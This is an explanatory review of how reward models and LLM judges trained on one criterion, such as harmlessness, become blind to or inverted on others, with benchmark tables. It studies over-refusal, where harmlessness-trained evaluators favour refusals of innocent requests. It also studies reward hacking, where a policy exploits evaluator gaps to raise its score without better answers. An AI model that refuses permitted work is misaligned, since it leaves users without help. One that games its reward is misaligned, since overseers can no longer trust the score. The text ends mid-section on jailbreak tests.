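# Loss of Sensitivity in Reward Models and Judges Trained on One Criterion at a Time

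## What is an evaluator, and when is it blind to a criterion?

Developers train large language models partly on scores from another model, called the evaluator. The evaluator grades answers from the model in training, called the policy, and the policy changes so that its answers earn higher grades. People cannot grade every answer in a long training run, so an evaluator grades them instead, based on what it learned from a sample of human choices or on written instructions.

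A criterion is one quality of an answer, such as accuracy or politeness. An answer can be accurate but rude, or safe but useless. An evaluator that grades harmlessness well may grade helpfulness badly, and this can harm the policy, which learns from the grades. If the evaluator scores true and false answers alike, training does not favour true ones, and if it scores false answers higher, training pushes the policy towards them. Researchers have studied parts of this problem for several years, mostly with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two criteria, but they have seldom followed it from the evaluator's training through to the policy's behaviour.

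### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then have that model write two answers to each of many prompts, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

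*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic that collected preference data separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Each comparison had equal weight in training, and its label recorded only which reply was preferred, not why.

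A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, a scalar. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the two scores, the margin, into a probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. A margin of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. Only the margin counts, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out: adding the same constant to both scores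 leaves the predicted preference where it was.

No term in the loss represents a criterion. A reward model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the winner, whether that feature is the quality the workers had in mind or something that merely accompanied it. If refusals usually win in a set of harmlessness comparisons, for example, the model can reach a low loss by scoring refusals highly, without learning that a refusal is a poor reply to an innocent question.

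In the last phase the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. They say it also preserves some variety, because the policy might otherwise produce only a single high-scoring reply. With the penalty, the best possible policy is the starting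 model reweighted towards high scores. The protection depends on the penalty's weight, β. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 and thought it likely had a very minor effect during most of training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The trained policy still contains an implicit reward model, because each reward function has one best policy under the penalised objective. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and the starting model's probability for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

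### Judges

The other common evaluator is a judge, a language model that receives its criteria as text and replies in text. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore length, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

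In practice, a judge gets its criteria from its prompt, while a scalar reward model learns them from preference data. A developer who wants a judge to consider politeness can add a line to the prompt. Doing the same for a scalar reward model requires new preference data and another round of training, and the developer cannot directly read what the model learned. A judge can therefore miss a criterion simply because nobody wrote it in the prompt.

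The two types now overlap, though. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists hybrids that produce both a number and a critique. Developers now train judges on preference data as well, and usually call these judges generative reward models. Large developers use them as training signals. For example, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

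Training a judge brings back the difficulty of the scalar model. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) argues that a judge rewarded only for naming the right winner soon learns to rely on length or formatting, because these often predict the label, and then generates plausible-sounding criteria to match its choice. If so, a judge's written reasons are weak evidence of what determined its verdict. The paper's own judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, gives a verdict on each criterion and only then chooses a winner. In training, it earns reward only if the choice is right and the differences match reference evidence.

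Naming a criterion also doesn't ensure that a judge will keep it separate from the others. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect of a text, and found that judges confuse the criteria. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges' tendency to give similar scores on every dimension even when the text is objectively weaker on some. Psychologists call the same pattern in human raters the halo effect. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time in its main runs, rather than the whole rubric (the written list of criteria).

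### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity to a criterion is how reliably an evaluator prefers the better of two outputs that differ on that criterion and match on the others. An evaluator that picks the better output in 95 of 100 such pairs is highly sensitive, while one that picks it in 50 does no better than chance.

The matching is the hard part. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a test set in which the negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment altogether will still score the positive texts higher on average, and a tester who compares the averages will credit it with a sensitivity that it lacks. They define the quantity of interest as a causal effect instead,

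E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

which is the average change in score R when one attribute of the response Y to a prompt X switches from absent (0) to present (1) and everything else stays fixed.

Such pairs rarely exist, so Reber and colleagues ask a language model to rewrite each response with the attribute flipped. The rewrite also corrects typos and grammar, so they have the model rewrite it again to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites, which have both been corrected. This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. The result is an average change in score, so it can disagree with a count of correct rankings. A few large changes can determine the average even when the evaluator ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

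Some studies of judges use "sensitivity" more loosely. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, measures how verdicts respond to controlled edits of the prompt, the rubric or the answer. The paper warns that a judge may stay stable under every edit while applying an incorrect rubric. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) studies an opposite fault, distracted evaluation, in which the verdict changes after an edit that leaves the stated criterion untouched. A judge can be swayed by length and still be sensitive to accuracy, so showing that a judge is distracted does not show that it is blind to a criterion.

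### Blind, inverted and outweighed

Suppose an evaluator scores answers on two criteria, a and b, each running from 0 to 10, by the rule score = 0.1a + 1.0b. Two answers both have 5 on b, but one has 9 on a and the other has 2. They score 5.9 and 5.2, which is the right order. The evaluator will correctly order every pair that matches on b, so its sensitivity to a is perfect by the definition above. But if the weaker answer's b rises from 5 to 6, that answer scores 6.2 and wins, although it is seven points worse on a and only one point better on b. We say that a is *outweighed* in this evaluator, meaning that it reliably ranks answers correctly on a only when they match on the other criteria.

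The other two failures depend on the evaluator's weight on criterion *a*. If the weight is zero, the evaluator is *blind* to *a* and ranks matched pairs at chance. If the weight is negative, the evaluator is *inverted* and ranks the worse output higher.

| Evaluator | Scoring rule | Matched pair: (a=9, b=5) against (a=2, b=5) | Unmatched pair: (a=9, b=5) against (a=2, b=6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0a + 1.0b | 5.0 against 5.0, a tie | 5.0 against 6.0, wrong on a |
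| Inverted | −0.1a + 1.0b | 4.1 against 4.8, wrong on a | 4.1 against 5.8, wrong on a |
| Outweighed | 0.1a + 1.0b | 5.9 against 5.2, right on a | 5.9 against 6.2, wrong on a |

All three evaluators fail on the unmatched pair, so their results differ only on the matched pair. Even there, noise can hide the difference. A one-point lead on criterion a gives the outweighed evaluator a margin of 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a predicted preference of 52.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% in a small sample.

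Outweighing is also the only one of the three that can be correct. For example, harmlessness ought to override helpfulness when a user asks for help with a bank robbery. Whether trading ten points of a for one of b is a fault depends on the exchange rate the developers wanted, and preference data rarely include one.

Published results are often ambiguous in this way. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and tested them on pairs from XSTest, which includes both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. The models picked the better reply 98.67% of the time on the requests to refuse, but only 5.76% of the time on the requests to answer, where guessing would give 50%. The second figure could reflect inversion, but an evaluator with a small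 positive weight on helpfulness and a large one on refusing would also produce it, because an answer and a refusal differ in much besides helpfulness. Either kind of evaluator would have a similar effect on a policy trained on its scores.

### How an evaluator comes to miss a criterion

Tanwar and Atanasova used *single-criterion training*, in which each model saw only harmlessness comparisons or only helpfulness comparisons from the beginning. A low score on the absent criterion therefore shows that the model did not learn that criterion from its training, or learned something that works against it. It does not show that the model forgot anything it had learned from earlier preference data.

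Forgetting requires *sequential training*, in which developers train a model on one criterion's data and then continue from the resulting weights on another's. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure. They trained a reward model on all the criteria in a dataset together (joint training), made a copy for each criterion, trained each copy further on its own criterion alone, and measured how far its accuracy fell on the others. Every copy starts from the same model, whose accuracies are known, so a fall shows that the copy lost accuracy it once had. Their summary statistic averages the squares of the falls and ignores any gains, so it measures harm to the other criteria rather than the net effect of the extra training.

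In *deliberate omission*, the experimenter leaves a criterion out of the judge's instructions, or out of the rubric that supplies a policy's reward, to see what happens without changing the evaluator's weights. *Curse of Knowledge* describes a similar problem, which it calls criteria loophole bias, where an incomplete evaluation framework distorts verdicts. The judge may still be able to assess the missing criterion, and adding it to the instructions may be enough to make the judge apply it. An evaluator that has lost the ability in training needs more than a new instruction. Writers nevertheless cite studies of one setup as evidence about another.

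### Three links

The worry about training evaluators on one criterion at a time consists of three linked claims, and each can be false even if the other two are true.

The *evaluator link* is the claim that narrow or sequential training lowers an evaluator's sensitivity to the other criteria. Testing it requires only an evaluator and suitable pairs. The experiments by Tanwar and Atanasova and by Wu and colleagues both concern this claim.

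The *policy link* is the claim that a policy trained on an evaluator's scores will learn to exploit what the evaluator overlooks. Bai and colleagues regard this as a standing risk because training maximises the score, so the policy may exploit any weakness in the reward model to gain reward without behaving better as judged by human evaluators. Whether this happens in a given case is an empirical question. A policy learns only from answers that it produces, so if the starting model almost never writes the kind of bad answer that the evaluator overlooks, training has little to reinforce. A strong KL penalty makes such answers even rarer.

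The *quality link* is the claim that the outputs get worse on the missed criterion as a result. Testing it requires a measure independent of the training score, such as human ratings or a separate evaluator. Quality may hold up despite a gap if the missed criterion tends to rise and fall with one that the evaluator registers, as when more helpful answers are mostly also more accurate. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure declines. An experiment that omits a criterion on purpose can demonstrate reward hacking but leave the evaluator link untested, because the experimenter created the gap.

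## How does an evaluator trained on one criterion judge another?

Reward models trained on a single criterion usually judge other criteria badly, and several do worse than guessing. Judges given their criteria in words also have trouble after fine-tuning, although broader training seems to help. This evidence concerns only the evaluators.

### Early results at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of their data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each. Models trained on only one criterion had accuracy "far below random chance levels" on the other. The researchers plotted the accuracies but gave no percentages in the text, so readers can only estimate the shortfall from the curves. Larger models performed better when the mixture included some data on both criteria, but greater size did not prevent the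 failure in models trained on one alone.

They also thought this conflict was unusual. When they mixed their data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be a hard case, and results for this pair could overstate the problem for criteria that conflict less.

Meta faced the same tension in 2023 while building its chat model Llama 2. It collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each. The helpfulness model also trained on safety comparisons and public datasets. About a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, because Meta found that including it improved accuracy on pairs where both replies were safe. The table gives each model's accuracy on pairs from Meta and from Anthropic, where guessing would score 50%.

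| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |

Each model did better on its own criterion, but the safety model's performance fell much more when it judged the other one. It trailed the helpfulness model most on pairs with the clearest difference in helpfulness. When Meta's annotators had called one reply "significantly better", the safety model scored 64.6% and the helpfulness model 80.7%. On pairs that annotators could barely separate, the two models were less than three points apart.

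Neither of Meta's models fell below chance, but SteamSHP-XL, an outside model that Meta tested for comparison, did. It was trained to predict which of two replies people find more helpful, and it chose correctly on 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. A modest share of data on the second criterion may be enough to raise an evaluator's accuracy from below chance to slightly above it, although Meta's models also differed from the others in size, data and annotation guidelines.

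### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova give the most detailed figures. They used six small language models, three each from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model in three separate ways: on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both. They used three random seeds for each, producing 54 reward models.

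The helpful-only and harmless-only models learned their own criteria about equally well. On held-out comparisons of the kind they were trained on, the helpful-only models scored 69% to 75%, depending on the base model, and the harmless-only models scored 70% to 74%. Failed training therefore cannot explain a low score on the other criterion.

Most of the tests came from RewardBench, a public collection of pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Guessing would score 50% on every row of the table below. The figures are averages over the six base models and three seeds.

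| Test (number of pairs) | Better reply | Harmless-only | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy (100) | GPT-4 Turbo's answer, over the much weaker Alpaca 7B's | 17.8% | 87.4% |
| AlpacaEval Hard (95) | Tulu 2 70B's answer, over the older davinci-003's | 15.9% | 95.6% |
| XSTest, should respond (250) | An answer to a harmless request | 5.8% | 91.4% |
| XSTest, should refuse (154) | A refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% |
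| Refusals Dangerous (100) | A refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| LLMBar Natural (100) | The answer that follows the instruction | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| LLMBar Neighbor (134) | The same, over a wrong answer that looks better | 74.3% | 23.5% |
| LLMBar GPTInst (92) | As for Neighbor | 64.7% | 22.8% |
| LLMBar GPTOut (47) | As for Neighbor | 63.7% | 40.7% |
| LLMBar Manual (46) | As for Neighbor | 65.5% | 20.7% |

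On ordinary requests, the harmless-only models usually preferred the weaker answer, whichever base model they were trained from, though the degree varied. On AlpacaEval Easy, the GPT-2 models chose the better answer 7% or 8% of the time, and the SmolLM2 models between 22% and 35%. On dangerous requests, the helpful-only models almost never preferred the refusal. Across 18 models and 100 pairs, they did so about four times in 1,800 comparisons.

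An average near chance can also combine scores that are far from it. RewardBench includes 447 pairs that set a human's solution to a maths problem against a model's incorrect one. Among the harmless-only models, the three GPT-2 models scored between 64% and 76% on these pairs, and the three SmolLM2 models scored between 19% and 32%. The overall average was 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

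Tanwar and Atanasova also used two newer benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In both, they say, the evaluator picks the best of several replies, but they do not state how many. RewardBench 2 normally offers four, so chance would be 25%. The harmless-only and helpful-only models scored close to that when judging whether a reply followed precise instructions (26.3% and 23.3%), and only a little above it on factual accuracy (32.5% and 27.7%). RM-Bench normally scores replies two at a time, so chance would be 50%, and the models scored 50.1% and 49.6% on its chat questions. If these chance levels are right, neither kind of training taught the models much about accuracy.

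### Blind, or trained to prefer the opposite?

The harmless-only models scored 6% on XSTest's 250 answerable requests, the lowest of these scores. An evaluator that guessed would score between about 44% and 56% in 95 of 100 attempts, so a lack of sensitivity can't explain the result. The models had learned something that usually led them to prefer the worse reply.

Whether that is a fault depends on how a perfect evaluator of the trained criterion would rank the same pair. When a user asks for something dangerous, the reply that complies is more helpful in a narrow sense, so a perfect judge of helpfulness alone would always prefer it and score 0% on the dangerous requests. The helpful-only models' 0.2% is therefore close to what they were trained to achieve. That score is a good reason not to use such a model alone, but it provides little evidence about whether narrow training damages an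 evaluator.

The harmless-only models' results on ordinary requests are harder to justify. In a typical AlpacaEval pair, neither answer is harmful, so a perfect judge of harmlessness would have no preference and score about 50%. These models scored 18% and 16%. XSTest's answerable requests sound alarming but are innocent, so answering and refusing are both harmless. The models still chose the refusal 94% of the time. Something other than harmlessness must have made them favour the less helpful reply.

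The harmless-only models may have learned to mark helpfulness down, or they may have learned to reward features that often accompany unhelpful replies, such as brevity, vagueness or refusal. The LLMBar results favour the second explanation. LLMBar's four adversarial sets pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that has better superficial quality, for example because it is longer or more fluent (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*). The harmless-only models did well on these sets, with all six base models scoring above 50% on all four.

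Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive or misleading replies. Robustness alone would not explain why the same models scored 44% on LLMBar's Natural set, which requires the same skill but doesn't include replies designed to mislead. A simpler explanation for both results is that the models gave lower scores to polished, forthcoming replies. This lowers their accuracy on AlpacaEval and raises it wherever the polished reply is the wrong one.

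A comparison with GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues ran it on the same sets, and it scored 64.2% on Neighbor, ten points below the average harmless-only model. On Natural it scored 93.5%, more than twice the harmless-only average. Reward models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on harmlessness comparisons, are unlikely to check instructions better than GPT-4 does. Narrow training raised scores outside its own criterion, but probably by accident.

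Even so, these pairs cannot fully show whether a criterion was inverted or only outweighed. Rewriting the replies, as Reber and colleagues do, could help. Tanwar and Atanasova looked inside the models instead of running such a test, and found that the two criteria compete for some of the same neurons.

### How Anthropic collected its harmlessness data

The way the data were collected probably helps explain why harmlessness training would lead a reward model to mark down good answers to ordinary questions. In Bai and colleagues' project, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one. The other reply entered the dataset as the preferred, "harmless" reply, whether or not it was any good.

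Bai and colleagues acknowledged that models could learn from their data what to avoid, but not how to respond well to a harmful request. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well. They wanted their models to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but the way they collected data made this very difficult to learn.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset and hand-labelled about 4,200 of the preferred harmless replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or gave a useful explanation of the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by writing nonsense, misunderstanding the question, repeating it or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

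In nearly half of the labelled comparisons, a failed reply was ranked above a harmful one. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by scoring failed replies highly, as it can with refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models may "learn to optimize for failures".

The audit also found that the two halves of this dataset cover almost entirely different subjects, which confounds every experiment that trains on one half and tests on the other. The helpfulness conversations are about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness conversations are about digital piracy, alcohol, relationships and slurs. Chehbouni and colleagues found only one topic common to both, the exchange between worker and model itself. Unfamiliar subjects alone should push accuracy towards 50%, so they do not explain scores of 6% or 18%, but they may explain some of the milder losses.

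For Meta's safety data, by contrast, annotators followed written safety guidelines and marked the reply they preferred, and Meta excluded any pair in which they had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. In 47% of the pairs, both replies were safe. Meta's safety model scored slightly above chance on helpfulness. This could be because better data prevent the reversal, but a tenth of the model's training data concerned helpfulness, which could explain the result equally well.

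Bai and colleagues planned to collect harmlessness data in which workers choose the best reply. Training a reward model only on that data would help show how much of the reversal comes from narrow training and how much from the labels. Until someone does this, the below-chance scores are better evidence about one widely used dataset than about single-criterion training in general.

Labels can also leave out a criterion that the instructions include. Bai and colleagues told workers on the helpfulness task that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness later scored 86% on a set of comparisons that also covered honesty. It was confidently wrong on three of them, each time preferring a detailed, well-written but misleading reply to one that admitted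 ignorance. One of the misleading replies explained American presidential elections but gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues note that people had written that reply, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so the example may also have been unlike anything in its training data.

### Judges that receive the criterion in words

Huang and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned judge still switches criteria when its prompt changes. They used four judges that other teams had built by training open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on examples of evaluation: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. The labels came from people for Auto-J and from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for the rest. Prometheus's training covered thousands of separate criteria, so it should be the best prepared for a new one.

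The tests covered factual accuracy in three settings (HaluEval), toxicity (ToxicChat) and safety (SALAD-Bench). For Auto-J and Prometheus, Huang and colleagues compared each judge's original, general prompt with one adapted to the criterion. Each test below has two possible outcomes, so guessing would score about 50% if they are equally common.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of summaries | Accuracy in dialogue | Safety |
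|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, general prompt | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Auto-J, adapted prompt | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| Prometheus, general prompt | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% | not tested |
| Prometheus, adapted prompt | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4, adapted prompt | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 98.8% |

On factual accuracy, Prometheus was close to guessing and Auto-J was not far above it, even though the researchers used the scoring threshold that worked best for each judge. Telling the judges to look for factual errors made no useful difference. On toxicity, Auto-J scored 87%, but most ToxicChat messages are harmless, so a judge can score well by rarely flagging any. Auto-J's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 52, compared with 83 for GPT-4.

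Auto-J gained 15 points on safety when the prompt named that criterion, so it could still respond to at least one instruction. This does not fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Auto-J and Prometheus have lost the general ability to understand instructions. Auto-J may have known enough about safety for the prompt to help, but too little about factual errors for any prompt to make a difference.

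Their other experiments support a weaker version of the claim. When they prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to the output format from their training and wrote no explanation first. The researchers also used the same data to train a small text classifier, which cannot follow instructions, and a judge that writes out its verdicts. On JudgeLM's own test, the classifier scored 81.3% and the judge scored 82.4%. Their verdicts agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4's. Much of what fine-tuning added was apparently a fixed way of classifying.

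The four fine-tuned judges behaved much like the helpful-only reward models. They scored between 53% and 70% on LLMBar's Natural set but only between 16.5% and 23.1% on its Neighbor set, where they usually chose the wrong but better-looking answer. Their training examples mostly concerned overall quality, and they had apparently learned to judge it by polish.

These results don't prove that fine-tuning made the judges forget anything, because the aspect-specific tests compared them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with their own base models. Those base models were small open models from 2023 and may never have been good at spotting factual errors.

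### Training judges on many tasks

Later developers tried to avoid the problem by training on more varied material. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFR-Judge, a family of judges built at Salesforce. The team gathered many datasets and wrote a rubric for each, keeping the original human annotators' instructions where they could find them. The judges learned to compare two replies, rate a single reply and answer yes-or-no questions about whether a reply meets a requirement.

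A larger model wrote several evaluations of each item for the training data. Wang and colleagues labeled evaluations that reached the correct verdict as preferred and the others as rejected, then trained the judge on them with DPO. They added examples with the explanation removed, because only a few words of a long critique determine the verdict and the rest dilute the training signal. They also trained the judge on the reverse task, reconstructing a reply from its evaluation. The full training set contained 680,000 preference pairs.

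The resulting SFR-Judge models did well on tests with very different criteria. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.1% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and 78.0% on checking whether a source document supports a claim. Auto-J scored 78.7% and 40.7% on the same tests. But SFR-Judge also had a newer base model, more data and a different training method, so the gap cannot be attributed to the variety of criteria alone.

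Skywork-Critic is a fairer comparison because it is the same size, comes from the same Llama 3.1 generation, and its developers trained it only to compare pairs. The two judges scored about the same on RewardBench, with 89.0% for Skywork-Critic and 88.7% for SFR-Judge, but on PreferenceBench, which tests fine-grained criteria, SFR-Judge scored 94.4% and Skywork-Critic 80.8%. Even this gap may be inflated, because Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge on data similar to what PreferenceBench's creators used.

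Wang and colleagues also report, as a strength, that their judges handle prompts and criteria that did not appear in training with little variation in performance. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy barely change when they changed the prompt, but considered this a failure. Stable accuracy fits either interpretation, because if the same reply is usually best on every criterion, a judge will look steady whether it understands every prompt or ignores them all. A better test would use pairs in which one reply is more accurate and the other more concise, and ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. A judge that follows its instructions should choose a different reply for each.

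### How fine-tuned judges age

A judge can lose accuracy when the answers it judges change, even if the criterion stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths or general-knowledge question. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the judge could not just learn which model was better. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on those from newer, stronger ones. On the maths questions, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

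Every judge trained on the weaker models' maths answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points. These judges assessed the weaker models' answers nearly as well as judges trained on those answers, and sometimes better. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in the training data, even when the answers came from the same models.

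Correctness was the only criterion, so a change of criterion can't explain these losses. Singh and colleagues show that changing either the questions or the source of the replies can lower accuracy by itself, and a researcher who tests a safety-trained judge on helpfulness usually changes both. The cross-criterion experiments lack a control for this, which would be to test the judge on new questions and new replies about safety. Only a loss beyond that baseline would suggest that the change of criterion had an effect.

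Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on the weaker models' answers and trained them further on the stronger models' answers. All three judges improved on the new answers. On the old answers, two of the three did better than judges trained only on the new ones, and the third did worse.

Wang and colleagues tried something closer to a change of criterion by further training the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge on 12,500 pairs about contextual evaluation, which means judging answers that should be based on a supplied document. They varied DPO's β, the setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the loosest setting, the judge scored 55.6% on a benchmark of contextual evaluation, slightly above OpenAI's o1. An ordinary Llama model of the same size, given the same training, scored only 45.2%. The judge's accuracy on the seven general benchmarks fell gradually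 as they loosened β, and even the most specialised version lost little.

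## Does training on a second criterion erase the first?

Training on a second criterion often weakens an evaluator on the first, but the loss is usually partial, and some pairs of criteria reinforce each other. The largest losses were in robotics, where a few hundred new comparisons damaged a working reward model. Most of this evidence is about the evaluator alone, although the robotics experiments also included training robots on the altered scores.

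### Narrow training after joint training

*Hummer* reports the most direct test on reward models for language. Wu and colleagues started from Llama 2-7B, an open language model, and trained a reward model jointly on the criteria for 1,000 steps. They then trained a separate copy of it on each criterion for 4,000 more steps, and tested every model on 1,000 held-out pairs per criterion.

The researchers did this for three datasets. Anthropic's has two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a large set of model-written replies with ratings, has four: helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers made the third, Hummer, by sorting UltraFeedback's replies differently to try to reduce conflict. GPT-4 compared 400 pairs of replies and named the quality that made one reply in each pair better. It then merged the resulting 37 qualities into six: accuracy,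 conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 scored the replies in every pair on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the criterion on which the two replies' scores differed most.

Their summary statistic is called Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC). For n criteria, let a(s) be the joint model's accuracy on criterion s, and let aᵢ(s) be the accuracy on s of the copy trained further on criterion i. Then

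ADC = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/(n−1)) Σₛ≠ᵢ min( aᵢ(s) − a(s), 0 )² ]

The minimum keeps each fall and replaces each gain with zero. Suppose there are three criteria, and the copy trained on accuracy loses 6 points on conciseness but gains 4 on tone. That copy contributes (6² + 0²)/2 = 18. The ADC is the average of these contributions across all copies.

Wu and colleagues label their results as percentages, but the results are averages of squares, so their unit is squared percentages. The table also gives the square roots, which are easier to interpret. The last column shows the same calculation for the categories of RewardBench instead of the dataset's own test pairs. "Hybrid sampling" mixes the joint training data to favour criteria on which the model lags, and Hummer-F is a version of Hummer without the closest comparisons.

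| Training data | Criteria | ADC | Typical fall (square root) | Typical fall on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 85.0 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Hummer, hybrid sampling | 6 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Hummer-F, hybrid sampling | 6 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

On Anthropic's data, a copy trained further on one criterion typically lost about nine points of accuracy on the other. This average is consistent with each copy losing 9.2 points, or with one losing 13 and the other nothing. The units are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's appendix refers to changes in "relative accuracy". If the falls are percentages of the starting accuracy, a model that began at 70% would have lost about 6.5 points rather than 9.2.

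Squaring also exaggerates the differences between the datasets. Wu and colleagues say that conflict in Hummer is eight to ten times lower than in the other datasets, even without hybrid sampling. In their own figures, the ratio is about five to seven without hybrid sampling and up to nine with it. The falls in accuracy differ only two- to threefold.

The procedure was also a severe test because each copy trained on one criterion for four times as long as the original model had trained on all of them. Where a criterion had too few pairs, the researchers reused them over several passes. They did not train a control copy for the same 4,000 steps on the full mixture, so ordinary overfitting could explain some of the loss.

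Hummer's lower scores have more than one possible explanation. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found that Anthropic's two halves cover different subjects, so a copy trained on one half also moves away from the subjects of the other. That can't explain the gap between UltraFeedback and Hummer, which use the same pool of replies. This gap could be because Hummer assigns each pair to a single criterion, so no pair can have opposite labels under two criteria. Hummer's six sets may also share a general preference for better answers, in which case training on one would teach much of what the others require.

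### Does the reward model still prefer safe replies?

Wu and colleagues also tested the narrowed copies on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. Each test pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

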